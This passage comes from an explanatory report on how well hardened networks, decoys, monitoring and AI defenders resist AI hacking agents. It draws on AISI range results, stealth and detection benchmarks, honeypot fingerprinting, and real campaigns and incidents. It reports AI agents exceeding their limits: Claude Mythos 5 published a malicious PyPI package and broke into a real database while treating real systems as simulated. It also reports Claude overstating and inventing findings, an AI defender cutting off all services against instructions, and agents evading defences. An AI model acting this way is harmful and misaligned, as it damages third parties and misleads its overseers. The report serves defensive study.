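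The two defences would probably also fail in different ways. AgentSnare's protection could weaken if an agent had a larger budget, or if its operator noticed that the stolen data was fake and sent the agent back with instructions to ignore the imitation computer. Those instructions would not help an agent that the router had already moved to the copy of the website, because its requests would go there whatever it believed. Its operator would have to realise that the whole website was a replica and then return as a visitor the router did not recognise.

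## Do hardened and unusual networks still defeat agents?

Hardening a network, unlike planting a decoy, doesn't depend on fooling the intruder. It also seemed likely to stop an agent working alone, because before April 2026 no publicly released model had finished even a weakly defended practice network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened network in every run they completed.

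### The Last Ones

The weakly defended network is a cyber range called The Last Ones. It imitates a small company's network, with about 20 hosts in four sections. Its designers built in a 32-step attack chain, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the chain, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

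Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 11 to 60 per cent. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts the improvement could be chance.

AISI warned that the range had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize agents for actions that would normally raise an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

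The Last Ones is equally weak evidence that resistance is what stops agents. Seven of Mythos Preview's ten attempts failed on a network that offered hardly any resistance. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a similar case, in which GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a result does not show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

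### Zero Energy

AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and use its own path through a company network designed with likely threats in mind. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

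The range imitates a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Its network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate, management and research systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing a network's accounts and what each may do. A forest is a self-contained directory with its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over the corporate forest does not automatically control the research one. Administrators do their privileged work on a dedicated machine, which keeps their passwords off ordinary computers. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes messages harder to alter or read in transit. It also has endpoint protection and single sign-on, which puts logins to many services under one set of controls. Zorz lists no decoys among the protections.

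Each model started with an attack computer that could reach the network, but without an account in the company's directories. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest and prove it by recovering a stored form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the models this goal but no directions for reaching it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
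|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, which left it with eleven successes in eleven completed runs. The lower end of the 95 per cent Wilson interval is 74 per cent for that result and 76 per cent for the other model's twelve in twelve. The true success rates could therefore be somewhat below 100 per cent, but both models were clearly reliable on this network.

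GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, both roughly a third of its median. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9 rightly objects that building a test is a different task from passing it, and that the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

A larger budget does not explain the advance over The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI had allowed up to 100 million per run on the easier range, where Mythos Preview usually failed. However, AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Its failures occurred under AISI's conditions, which a patient attacker could change.

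The Astra models' way of working may matter more than their speed. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Zorz, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and on knowledge of the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. Hardening removes the common weaknesses that learned routines look for, so an agent that relies only on those routines should run out of things to try. The Astra models investigated the network and devised new techniques when they got stuck.

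AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. The change may be partly due to the ranges, because an agent has less reason to do original research in a network with a planted route.

### What did the endpoint protection achieve?

Endpoint protection did not prevent the network from being compromised in any of the 23 completed Astra runs, but that result doesn't show how much it hindered the agents. An agent could have kept rewriting its programs as the software halted them until something worked, which would leave a trail of alerts. It could also have taken a route on which the software detected very little, and so might have left almost no alerts.

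The Zero Energy range had automated protection but no security team or AI system to act on alerts. In a company with staff on duty, they would have most of a day to notice a 15-hour run and nearly two days to notice a 42-hour one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC thinks attacks of this kind would probably be detectable.

GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy whenever its run finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, suggests that skill at evading detection does not explain the difference, since Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion challenges and Sol 51 per cent. This evidence is indirect, because Irregular's challenges may involve different protective software. Sol also averaged 94 per cent on Irregular's short exercises in attacking networks, which shows that scores on separate exercises can be a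 poor guide to success in a whole attack.

### How hard was the hardened network?

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A configuration error in its router let the models reach protected internal services, including the directory servers, without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. AISI says the models effectively started with a foothold in the network, although they had no login details.

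The result is therefore good evidence about how agents move through a hardened network, but poor evidence about whether they can break into one from outside. Movement inside the network still matters to defenders, since an intruder can gain a foothold by deceiving a single employee. The error also qualifies the statement that AISI left no way in, because AISI did not plant a route but accidentally removed a barrier that an intruder would otherwise have had to cross. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version, which should show how much the error mattered.

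AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because they did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard stores certain login secrets where the rest of the operating system can't read them. Intruders often use secrets found on one computer to get into the next, so its absence may have made some steps easier. It might equally have made little difference to agents that could look for another path, and only repeating the test with the protection on would show which is true.

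The Windows systems were also more than two months behind on security updates. Their updates dated from before September 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives that model's test dates as 10 to 13 November. A company that installs updates within days might have closed some of the openings the models used, though updates don't fix weaknesses that nobody has reported.

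The goal was also narrow, since an agent finished once it had one administrator's secret. It didn't have to find the valuable research, copy it out of the network or keep its access for a month, all of which take more time and give defenders more chances to notice. AISI says its results do not show whether a model could do these things, or cause harm, on a live network.

Zero Energy differs from a real company in some ways that could make an attack either easier or harder. It is small, with no cloud services and no real users, so an agent has less to search and fewer wrong turns to take, but also fewer careless people and forgotten machines to exploit.

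AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so its figures don't measure what a member of the public could do with them. Safeguards affect who can carry out such an attack but have little bearing on how well the network resists one. Defenders also can't count on safeguards for long. AISI compared open and closed models and found that the best downloadable models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. People can often strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects downloadable models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

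AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide could improve on them. That is correct for this range, but not necessarily for a real network with the same design, because the router error and the missing protections made the range easier than such a network would be.

### Two uses of the word hardened

Irregular's assessment found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems at first to contradict AISI's assessment, in which the same model solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs.

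Both findings can be true, because hardening is a matter of degree. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices but missed a few important ones. Irregular's "fully hardened" targets may have followed all the important ones, or they may have been single programs with no surrounding network to explore. A network gives an attacker more to combine, because a secure system may still trust an insecure one. The Astra models combined what they learned across systems.

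The wording matters because developers base decisions on it. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as Critical, its highest level, if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, and Zero Energy closely matches the second condition. It is much weaker evidence for the first, because that condition concerns many real systems and AISI tested one simulated company.

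The NCSC says the latest models could possibly, perhaps probably, compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards. It also says the result is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". This position fits the evidence well. Although AISI did not test a network with ordinary failings here, such a network is usually easier to enter than Zero Energy was meant to be.

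### Unfamiliar software and old machines

Zero Energy was hardened, but it ran mostly standard products and had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that collect in a real organisation. It therefore did little to test the other obstacle, irregular systems like the home-made file server in the earlier example. Many real networks are the opposite, with weak hardening and many unusual systems.

Some of the most useful direct observations come from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), in which Lin, Jones and colleagues had AI agents and ten human professionals look for weaknesses on a live university network with about 8,000 hosts. ARTEMIS, the team's own harness for directing several agents at once, found nine genuine weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. However, 18% of its reports were wrong.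 In one case, it mistook the page a server returns after a failed login for a sign that it had logged in.

ARTEMIS failed on one unusual machine, a Windows computer that people could operate through a web page showing its screen. Eight of the ten human testers found a serious weakness there. ARTEMIS, which worked with typed commands and handled graphical interfaces badly, reported some minor faults in the web page and moved on. It found the serious weakness only when the researchers gave it strong hints.

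ARTEMIS also had an advantage on an old management device whose encryption was so outdated that modern web browsers refused to open its page. The human testers gave up on the device. ARTEMIS did not depend on a browser, so it could exploit a weakness there that several testers had found on a newer device of the same kind.

Whether a machine counts as unusual depends partly on the visitor's tools. The agent failed to operate a screen that is routine for a person, but it had no trouble with old encryption that would be an obstacle for one. These cases show why a company can't assume that whatever confuses its own staff will confuse an agent. They involve only two machines on one network, though, and the failure with the screen may already be out of date, because a developer can give an agent a tool for operating one.

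A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and refuses those that resemble attacks, so a method that works on an unprotected copy of the site may fail on the real one. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on tasks that progress from a single vulnerable machine to vulnerable machines mixed with secure ones, then to chains of several machines, and finally to websites behind these firewalls. None of the models got past a firewall.

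That result describes the models of 2025, which also struggled with the more complicated tasks that had no filter, so their failures are hard to attribute to the filters alone. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. Zero Energy does not settle whether filters still defeat agents, since Zorz does not list one among its protections. An agent that runs experiments and repairs its own tools is better placed to handle an unexpected refusal than the earlier models were, but repeating *PACEbench* with the Astra models would provide much better evidence than that inference.

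AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in the spring, but according to AISI, the model got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure doesn't show how it would have handled the industrial ones. The newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so unusual equipment didn't always stop that model, at least in a range with no active defenders.

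Oddities might also protect a network by making an agent suspicious, as Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspected they do with people. An agent told to avoid decoys might leave a strange but genuine server alone. This is still a guess. Gemini CLI mistook some real applications for honeypots in the Honeyval tests, but those tests did not compare ordinary systems with odd ones.

A direct test would compare two versions of the same network with the same weaknesses and updates, one using standard products and ordinary names and the other using in-house equivalents. Some agents on the second version would also receive a manual for the unfamiliar software. If the manual removed most of the difference in results, the agents had lacked information about the system. If it removed little, they had probably found the system harder to operate. ARTEMIS succeeded on one machine after receiving hints, which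 suggests that it had lacked information there.

Even if unusual systems did defeat agents, making a network unusual would be a poor defence, because the owners of old and home-made systems may be unable to update or monitor them. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC wants organisations to replace or remove any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. The outdated encryption on the university network's old device kept out ten professionals, who might have reported the weakness, but it did not keep out the agent.

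### What kind of resistance, and against which agent?

Some agents can succeed in resistant environments. Two models got through Zero Energy, a network with separated directories and automated protection, in every attempt they were given. Any general claim that agents fail in such environments also needs a date, because a test that ended with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, would have fully supported it.

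Narrower claims are still unsettled, and one comparison suggests that agents need different abilities to handle deception and hardening. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all its completed runs, but it never reached an objective against Tracebit's nine traps when it ran inside ARTEX. The public model's built-in safeguards probably don't explain this failure, because ARTEX nearly always succeeded without the traps. Differences in harness and run length could explain part of the contrast.

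The two networks differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that traps can stop an agent that hardening cannot stop. A proper test would add traps to half the runs on Zero Energy and change nothing else. It would also show whether an agent that forms hypotheses about a network's software will form them about the intentions of the network's owner.

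## How visible are agents to monitoring, and what happens when a defender responds?

Zero Energy had no security team to act on alerts. On a network that has one, the outcome also depends on whether anyone notices the agent in time and can stop it. Canaries make the agent easier to notice, but most of what an agent does involves real machines that employees also use, so monitoring has to distinguish its activity from theirs.

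### How anomaly detection works

Anomaly detection software first records what is normal, such as how many files each employee opens in an hour and how often logins fail. It then scores new activity by how far it departs from this baseline, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold the defender sets.

Suppose employees at the hypothetical company with the shared folder usually open about 20 files an hour and rarely more than 100. A threshold of 100 would catch an agent that opens several hundred, but it would also flag an employee who copies a whole project to a laptop before a trip and miss an agent that needs only ten files. Lowering the threshold to 50 would catch more intruders but also flag more employees, so reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence.

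Attacks are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble, as it does with canaries that a company's own agents trip. Suppose a share b of all activity is hostile, and the software flags a share t of hostile activity and a share f of harmless activity. The probability that an alarm is genuine is bt / (bt + (1 − b)f). In an example from *Intrusion Detection*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture, b is 1 per cent, t is 90 per cent and f is 10 per cent, so about 92 per cent of alarms are false. If only one event in 100,000 were hostile, f would have to be below 0.001 per cent for even half the alarms to be genuine. For this reason, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor in intrusion detection.

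Accuracy is also a misleading measure when attacks are rare. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the network traffic of agents doing ordinary work and of agents carrying out attacks. They tested 13 existing methods of telling the two apart without reading the encrypted contents. Of the 209 test runs, 189 were harmless, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been 90.4 per cent accurate. All 13 methods were more than 90 per cent accurate, but seven caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs, and one of those seven was exactly 90.4 per cent accurate while catching only three. Another method caught 17 and flagged only two harmless runs. Even so, if one run in a thousand were malicious, about 93 per cent of its alarms would be false.

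### Volume, speed and repetition

An agent exploring an unfamiliar network tends to send far more requests than an employee who knows where things are. It also works faster and often repeats a failed step with small changes. This behavior can stand out from normal activity, but only if the monitoring records it.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. They worked on a staging copy, a separate test version that held no real data. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data researchers should not see. One model found a previously unknown five-step route to other users' data for under £150.

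The staging copy had the same detection systems as the real platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI published no times for the alerts, so it is unclear whether a security team could have stopped the models before they reached the data.

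An agent's visibility also depends on what it is doing. Four of the methods that Li and colleagues tested caught nearly all the attacks on a website but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox. Attacks on websites produce distinctive traffic, while an agent writing malicious code looks, from outside, much like one writing any other code.

Harmless programs can behave like agents. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked for agents that employees run without approval. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. In a small test on one workstation, two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Their own detector, which also identified the service each program was using, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its five rounds.

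That solution is less useful against intruders. It works when the agent runs on a monitored machine, but an intruder's agent may well run on the intruder's own computer. The defender then sees only the requests the agent sends, so the agent's behaviour may be most of the available evidence.

Researchers have looked for behaviour that is more specific to language models. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) proposes that agents will show bursts of actions less than a second apart, with longer pauses while the model plans. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) used timing and other traffic features to distinguish six kinds of web agent, human users and traditional crawlers, without error in its own tests. Both studies concern agents that browse websites, so their results may not apply to an agent attacking a company's network.

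### How noisy are agents by default?

Dawson and Wood (2026) built *StealthBench* to measure how much agents reveal their presence. They started with 11 recorded runs in which security-testing agents had found real weaknesses but had also leaked information, made needless noise or caused damage. Because these runs were chosen for their mistakes, they can't show how often agents make them, so the researchers built 14 test tasks from the incidents and ran eight models on them, producing 771 usable runs. The instructions did not mention stealth, so the results show how agents behave by default, not how quiet they could be if told to be.

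Agents completed the task in 68.4 per cent of runs. A panel of judges found that they did so without a lapse in stealth in 43.8 per cent of all runs, and with one in 24.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 most often completed the task without a lapse, in 53.8 per cent of its runs. Dawson and Wood conclude that even the best model fails to operate stealthily on nearly half its runs, but this includes the 19 per cent in which it never completed the task. About two-thirds of its completed runs had no lapse.

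Whether a run was clean seems to have depended more on the task than on the model. Every model was clean in every run of one task, and no model was ever clean on four others. The two models that completed the fewest tasks, Trinity Large and Nemotron 3 Ultra, had the highest share of clean runs among their completed runs. This may only be because they mostly completed tasks with an obvious clean solution.

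A more serious limitation is that the three judges were language models that also took the test as agents. All three agreed on 88 per cent of runs, but they could share blind spots, and no human expert checked their verdicts. The researchers also did not test any detection product. Some of the lapses, such as altering a real user's account when a test account would have done, are bad practice for an authorised tester but not necessarily easy to detect. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how many of these runs a company's monitoring would have caught.

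### The race to respond

Detection prevents harm only if it leaves enough time to act. Winn Schwartau, a security author, writes this condition as P > D + R, where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to respond. In his example, robbers attack a jeweller's window, the alarm goes off after one second and the police arrive two minutes later. The robbers have 121 seconds inside if the glass breaks at once, but the police arrive before they get in if it holds for three minutes.

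On a network, P is the time the attacker needs to reach its goal. Hardening can lengthen P, while better monitoring shortens the detection time, D, and automatic blocking shortens the response time, R. In Tracebit's first trial, canaries gave eight minutes' warning, which was the time left for R.

Defenders have to plan for fast attacks as well as typical ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, so a team that could find and remove it within eight hours would have stopped at least half its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and would still have succeeded. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a real intrusion in which AI agents helped the attacker succeed in less than ten hours.

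### AI attackers against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested an AI attacker against an AI defender. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that a company can run on its own computers. In the two most realistic exercises, the defender had administrator passwords, full documentation of the network and a 30-minute head start. Exercise A imitated a technology company, and exercise B imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency.

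| Exercise and defender | Attack detected after | Attack contained after | Machines taken over | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | – | – | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| A, Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 h | Never | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| A, alias2-mini | About 20 min | Never | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| B, none | – | – | All | About 48 h, over several sessions |
| B, Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 min | 48 min | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min |
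| B, alias2-mini | Never | Never | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min |

The Opus defender in exercise B met the formula's requirement by detecting the attacker's scans after 32 minutes and blocking them at the firewalls and mail servers 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get round the block and failed.

In exercise A, alias2-mini noticed the attacker sooner, after about 20 minutes, but did not respond effectively. It changed no passwords and left the factory-set logins on the monitoring tools. At 1 hour 44 minutes, the attacker took control of the domain, the central directory that manages the company's accounts. The defender later locked itself out by misconfiguring the login on its own machine. The short D did not help because the defender never completed R.

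The Opus defender did better in exercise A because it changed the passwords throughout the domain. But it left the factory logins on the monitoring system, where the attacker read the new passwords that the system had recorded. The paper says the defence tripled the time to compromise, from about 4 hours to 12, but those figures are the lengths of whole runs. The attacker had already copied the domain's password data after about four and a half hours. The fall from 11 machines to six may also not be due to the defence, because another undefended session ended with six machines too, after some workstations crashed.

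The two results of zero in exercise B also need careful interpretation. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker took no machines even though the defender never detected it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute this mainly to strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place. Attacks on this exercise were also slow without a defender, and one session of just over four hours captured only three machines. Both defended runs ended long before an undefended attacker would have taken the whole network. The study has only one run for each combination, so it documents a successful response but can't show how often one would work.

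The attacker's thousands of login attempts and scans also made it easier to detect, even though it had been instructed to be stealthy. The Opus defender in exercise B had 4,157 alerts to work from by the time it identified the attack. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overestimate how well defenders would detect a quieter attacker.

Defenders won most clearly on two less complex ranges, with 6 and 30 machines, where each run lasted an hour. Without a defender, the attacker captured its first machine on the smaller range after 29 minutes and ended with all 6. On the larger range, it captured its first after 22 minutes and ended with 20. When a single defender was in charge of every machine, the attacker captured none on either range. On the six-machine range, that defender finished its hardening within about 11 minutes, well before the attacker would have captured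 anything, so it won by lengthening P and didn't have to detect the attack first.

On the 30-machine range, however, the defenders achieved this by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, despite instructions to keep the services running. A company that did the same would also lock out its customers and staff, and the study's scores do not reflect that harm.

An AI defender can also be a target. In an early run, the attacker found the defender's instructions on a machine the two agents shared and used the administrator passwords in them to bypass the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

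### What a response costs

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, did account for the disruption a defender causes. They ran 134 two-hour attacks on a test network of 37 machines. Neither side used a language model. The attacker was an automated tool for security exercises, and two of the defenders were programs that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. Every 30 seconds, a defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network or wait. It incurred a running penalty for each machine the attacker controlled and each one it had disabled itself, weighted by the machine's importance.

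The researchers compared the learned defenders with doing nothing and with a simple rule that responded to every alert. Five people experienced in reading logs also tried the task. The table gives the average costs, where lower is better, with simulated employees working on the network. The direct attacker headed for one server, while the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

| Defender | Cost against direct attacker | Cost against exploring attacker |
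|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Responds to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, with false and missing alerts in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 (three people) | 2,875 (two people) |

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to less total harm than any automated defence. Against the exploring attacker, only the defender trained with unreliable alerts did better than doing nothing, and its results varied widely. The automated defenders usually limited the intrusion, but they disabled so many machines that their response did more harm than the attack.

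False alerts were a large part of the problem. The simulated employees raised the average chance of a false alert for each type of tracked event from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent per 30-second step. At the higher rate, a 240-step run produces about eight false alerts for each type. A defender that responds to every alert will soon disable healthy machines, and Nyberg and colleagues suggest that dealing with false alerts may also have given the attacker more time.

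The ranking depends on how much harm an intrusion does. Using the average costs against the direct attacker, damage would have to count for about 3.4 times as much for the best automated defender to beat doing nothing, and about 1.1 times as much for the human defenders to do so. A company that could lose irreplaceable data might reasonably accept far more disruption than this scoring allows.

People were best at ignoring false alerts, and their costs were low against both attackers. Five participants are too few for a precise comparison, though the gap against the exploring attacker is large. The participants also knew an attack was under way and had to concentrate for only two hours, whereas a night-shift analyst may go months without seeing a real attack.

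Comparing each defender with no defence also exposed a mistake. For several rounds the attack tool was faulty, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping its attacks. They discovered the fault only when the attacks also failed without a defender. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to check that the attacker worked.

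## What have agents done on real networks?

In a laboratory trial, the researchers already know that the attacker is an agent. On the internet, a server's owner first has to work out which requests come from people, which from scripts and which from language models.

### Decoys on the open internet

In late 2024, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, set up decoy servers to look for AI attackers. The servers ran a modified version of Cowrie, had weak logins and appeared in search engines that list machines on the internet. After a visitor logged in, some of the server's replies contained an instruction or a puzzle in plain English, which a language model could respond to but an ordinary script could not. A person could respond too, so Palisade measured how long each response took. Its own test agents often replied within about 1.5 seconds, faster than most people can read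 and type.

Over three months, the servers recorded 7,584,034 interactions. Eight visitors responded to the text, but only one was also fast enough for Palisade to count it as a confirmed agent. Palisade put the share of AI attacks at about one in a million, which is right only if all eight were agents. At least one of the other seven often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, which suggests a person. Counting only the confirmed agent gives one in 7.6 million.

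With a single detection, the expected number in a similar three months could be from about 0.2 to 5.7 (the 95 per cent Wilson interval). Agents that the servers missed are a bigger source of uncertainty. An agent that ignored the text would have looked like a script, and Palisade had not yet measured how often its tests missed an agent or mistook a person for one. One script can also produce thousands of interactions, so the share of attackers who used agents may have been well above one in a million. The result is good evidence that agents were rare among attackers who target weakly protected servers in bulk, at a time when the models were much weaker than today's.

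A Palisade researcher who publishes as Reworr has since worked on the harder problem of identifying which agent is attacking. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that release fake credentials only after the visitor supplies some information. Some require the visitor to name its model, and others collect a few sentences of writing, because models differ in wording and in the details they include.

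The researchers ran 15 models against these services. The name a model gave identified it correctly in 84 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the service. Its writing alone identified it in 36 to 54 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for random guessing. A classifier that combined the two was right in 90 to 92 per cent of runs, and its accuracy hardly changed when the agent had a kind of task or a harness that was new to the classifier. A separate service, which observed how the attacker's software handled ordinary requests, correctly identified which of four harnesses the attacker was using in 92 per cent of runs.

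All the attackers in these tests were agents, so the figures do not measure how often a service would misidentify a person or a script as an agent. Claude Opus 5 ran in only one harness, which no other model used, so its results cannot distinguish traces left by the model from traces left by the harness.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether a plain prompt injection could still make agents reveal their model name. Across five models, their own service obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injection obtained it in none of 30. The agents recognised the injection as an attempt to manipulate them, but 27 times they still sent something to the address it gave. Palisade's method might therefore still reveal that an agent is present, but it would also alert the agent that it has probably met a trap.

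A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts. In one, the service identified the model as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The laboratory tests included neither the model nor the harness. The researchers could check the service's answers in the laboratory, but nobody can check this one, and they describe such findings as sparse so far.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

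When attackers use a model through its developer's own service, the developer can see much more than the owner of a decoy can. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

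That percentage describes the agent's share of the work, and it's a poor guide to how much the attackers depended on people. A person who chooses the target and decides when to take the data may do very little of the work and still determine the outcome.

The people also had to check what the agent told them. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but gave no error rate to compare with the 18 per cent of ARTEMIS's reports that were wrong on the university network. Agents can make these errors without encountering a decoy, so researchers who count false successes in a trial of decoys need to know how many the same agent reports on a network without decoys.

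Claude also wrongly believed that the attacks were authorised tests, because the operators had told it so and had said they worked for a security company.

### ARTEX in the hands of criminals and states

In March 2026, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) still described attackers' use of agents as early experimentation, not yet seen at scale and limited by unreliability and operational risk. ARTEX came out in July, and by late November Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups that had abused it: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. According to Greig's *Microsoft* (2026), the last two are Chinese state-backed groups, and North Korean groups have also adopted the tool.

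Criminals use ARTEX too. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that Storm-3358, a financially motivated attacker, began using it against financial organisations in October. In the same month, the security company CrowdStrike described an ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which the attacker stole data. Its report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), does not tie the attacker to any known group. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model to attack several high-value targets.

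Microsoft says that these groups use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as reconnaissance and attacks on web applications. Greig quotes the company as saying that the tool "does not introduce new attack techniques" but can get from reconnaissance to lasting, privileged access within minutes. Without a count of failed attempts, this does not show how often the tool succeeds. ARTEX does nothing to hide by default, and Microsoft considers its fast, varied and repetitive requests the most durable sign of its use.

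The same tool triggered Tracebit's canaries within minutes and ran NebuSec's code inside its own container, but its operators have used it in damaging campaigns. An agent with poor judgement can still do a lot of harm on a network that has no traps, or where nobody responds to the alarms.

### Treating a real place as a test

In 2026, several agents mistook real systems for fake ones, the opposite of falling for a decoy. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A model therefore had reason, at first, to assume that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

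In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

Anthropic first said in July that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the systems were real, the researchers showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion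 only three times, or for 1 per cent of its actions. For 72 per cent, it took the systems to be simulated, and for the rest it did not address the question.

The gap between 79 and 1 is somewhat inflated, because the copies had to answer a question that the model could ignore during the run. It would also help to know how often the copies call a result real when it comes from an actual simulation. But the 72 per cent is hard to dismiss, because in those cases the model considered what it was looking at and chose the less likely answer.

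Its view also became more fixed over time. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of answers. By action 250 of roughly 1,880, it did so in only about 15 per cent, although it had seen more evidence by then that the internet was real.

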